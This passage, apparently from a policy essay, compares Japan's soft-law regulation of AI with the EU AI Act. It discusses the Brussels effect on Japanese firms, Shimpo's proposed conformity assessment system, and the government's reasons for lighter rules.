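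The EU AI Act's effect on companies is harder to judge. In March 2025, the lawyer Takafumi Ochiai said in *個人情報を取り巻く近年の動向* (2025) that the Act had not yet led many firms outside the EU to adopt its rules voluntarily, although large companies were starting to prepare risk-management frameworks. Ochiai thought the Act's categories of AI could be a useful reference. The University of Tokyo's *ブリュッセル効果への対応* (2025), a report on an event held the same month, also describes the effect as limited compared with the GDPR's. One likely reason is that nearly every company handles personal data, while far fewer sell high-risk AI.

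The event report also warned that Japanese firms could come under the Act by developing AI under contract or by fine-tuning someone else's model, which means training it further for a particular task. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines suggesting that a firm takes on a model provider's duties if this further training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Most small firms would stay far below that threshold.

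The Act attracted plenty of interest. The University of Tokyo held five events on it between December 2024 and July 2025, and the Paris office of JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, ran a seminar on it in October 2025. But a company that studies a law because it sells in Europe is only preparing to comply. The Osaka firm would be better evidence of a Brussels effect if it gave its Japanese customers the European version too.

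Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term, argues that this happens when maintaining separate versions costs more than applying the strictest rules everywhere. By that test, the effect on the Osaka firm would probably be partial. Building one model with bias testing and logs and another without them would make little sense, but the firm could easily limit the EU registration, the European representative and the notices to applicants to its European business. Japanese applicants might therefore get a better-tested system without the information or legal rights that come with it in Germany. The postponement also gives the firm less reason to rebuild its product before late 2027.

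This evidence is mostly the impressions of lawyers and academics in 2025. It suggests that large Japanese firms were preparing for the EU AI Act, but it is too limited to show how many changed what they sell in Japan.

### Shimpo's proposal and the case for soft law

Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, has proposed an approach between the two systems. In *AI 規正論*, Shimpo (2023) argues that Japan should stop experimenting with soft law that depends entirely on firms' goodwill, but also wants to avoid the resistance that outright legal bans would meet. The title plays on *kisei*, the usual Japanese word for regulation, by replacing one character with another that means "correct", so that the word suggests putting things right rather than restricting them.

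The plan centres on a Japanese conformity assessment system for AI. The state would set rules for the whole process from research to sale but leave firms room to decide how to meet them. Technical standards would be "de facto" mandatory when a firm sold a product or service, and management standards would cover how it plans, checks and improves its work. The system would have a statutory basis and include a new AI commission.

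Under the plan, the Osaka firm would prove to Japanese customers what it can now only assert. If the Japanese standards matched the European ones, much of the testing could serve both markets. The EU and Japan already accept each other's assessments for some products, such as telecoms equipment, but they would need a new agreement for AI. The plan's main weakness is that it depends on good standards. Europe had to postpone its high-risk rules partly because its standards were late, and Japan's could be late too.

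The government's argument for lighter rules begins with Japan's weak position in AI. The official outline from Japanese Law Translation gives two reasons for the AI Promotion Act: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were worried about it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* reports that Japan ranked 12th in the world for private AI investment, and that the Act avoids strict rules to attract more. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, describes the wider policy as "agile", emphasizing innovation and AI systems that can work across borders. Guidelines are much quicker to revise than statutes, and the government published three versions of its business guidelines in two years.

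The EU's postponement supports the point about speed. The investment argument is less convincing, because Japan had no AI law when it ranked 12th, so strict AI rules cannot have kept investors away. At most, such rules might have reduced investment further.

Public worry is also an odd reason for a law without binding duties. The government cited many citizens' belief that AI needed regulation in its case for the bill, as summarised in the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (2025). Ogawa (2024), in *AI 規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, interviewed companies and surveyed the public, and found that both broadly accepted stricter rules for riskier AI. This suggests that they might accept something firmer than guidelines, though not necessarily fines like the EU's.

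Ishii's 2019 preference for Privacy by Design is closer to the government's position on the form of regulation, but an assessor under a system like Shimpo's could also check for such built-in protections. Ishii holds providers responsible for explaining how they handle data. The EU AI Act will make part of this responsibility a legal duty for the Osaka firm, whereas Japan's guidelines only recommend transparency. Ishii's positions are therefore compatible with both soft law and Shimpo's plan.

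Japan may soon change how it regulates AI. In its national AI plan of July 2026, Japan promises an "active and continuous" review of its AI rules, including the AI Promotion Act, and One Asia Lawyers regard the current law as transitional. The review may or may not lead to stricter rules.
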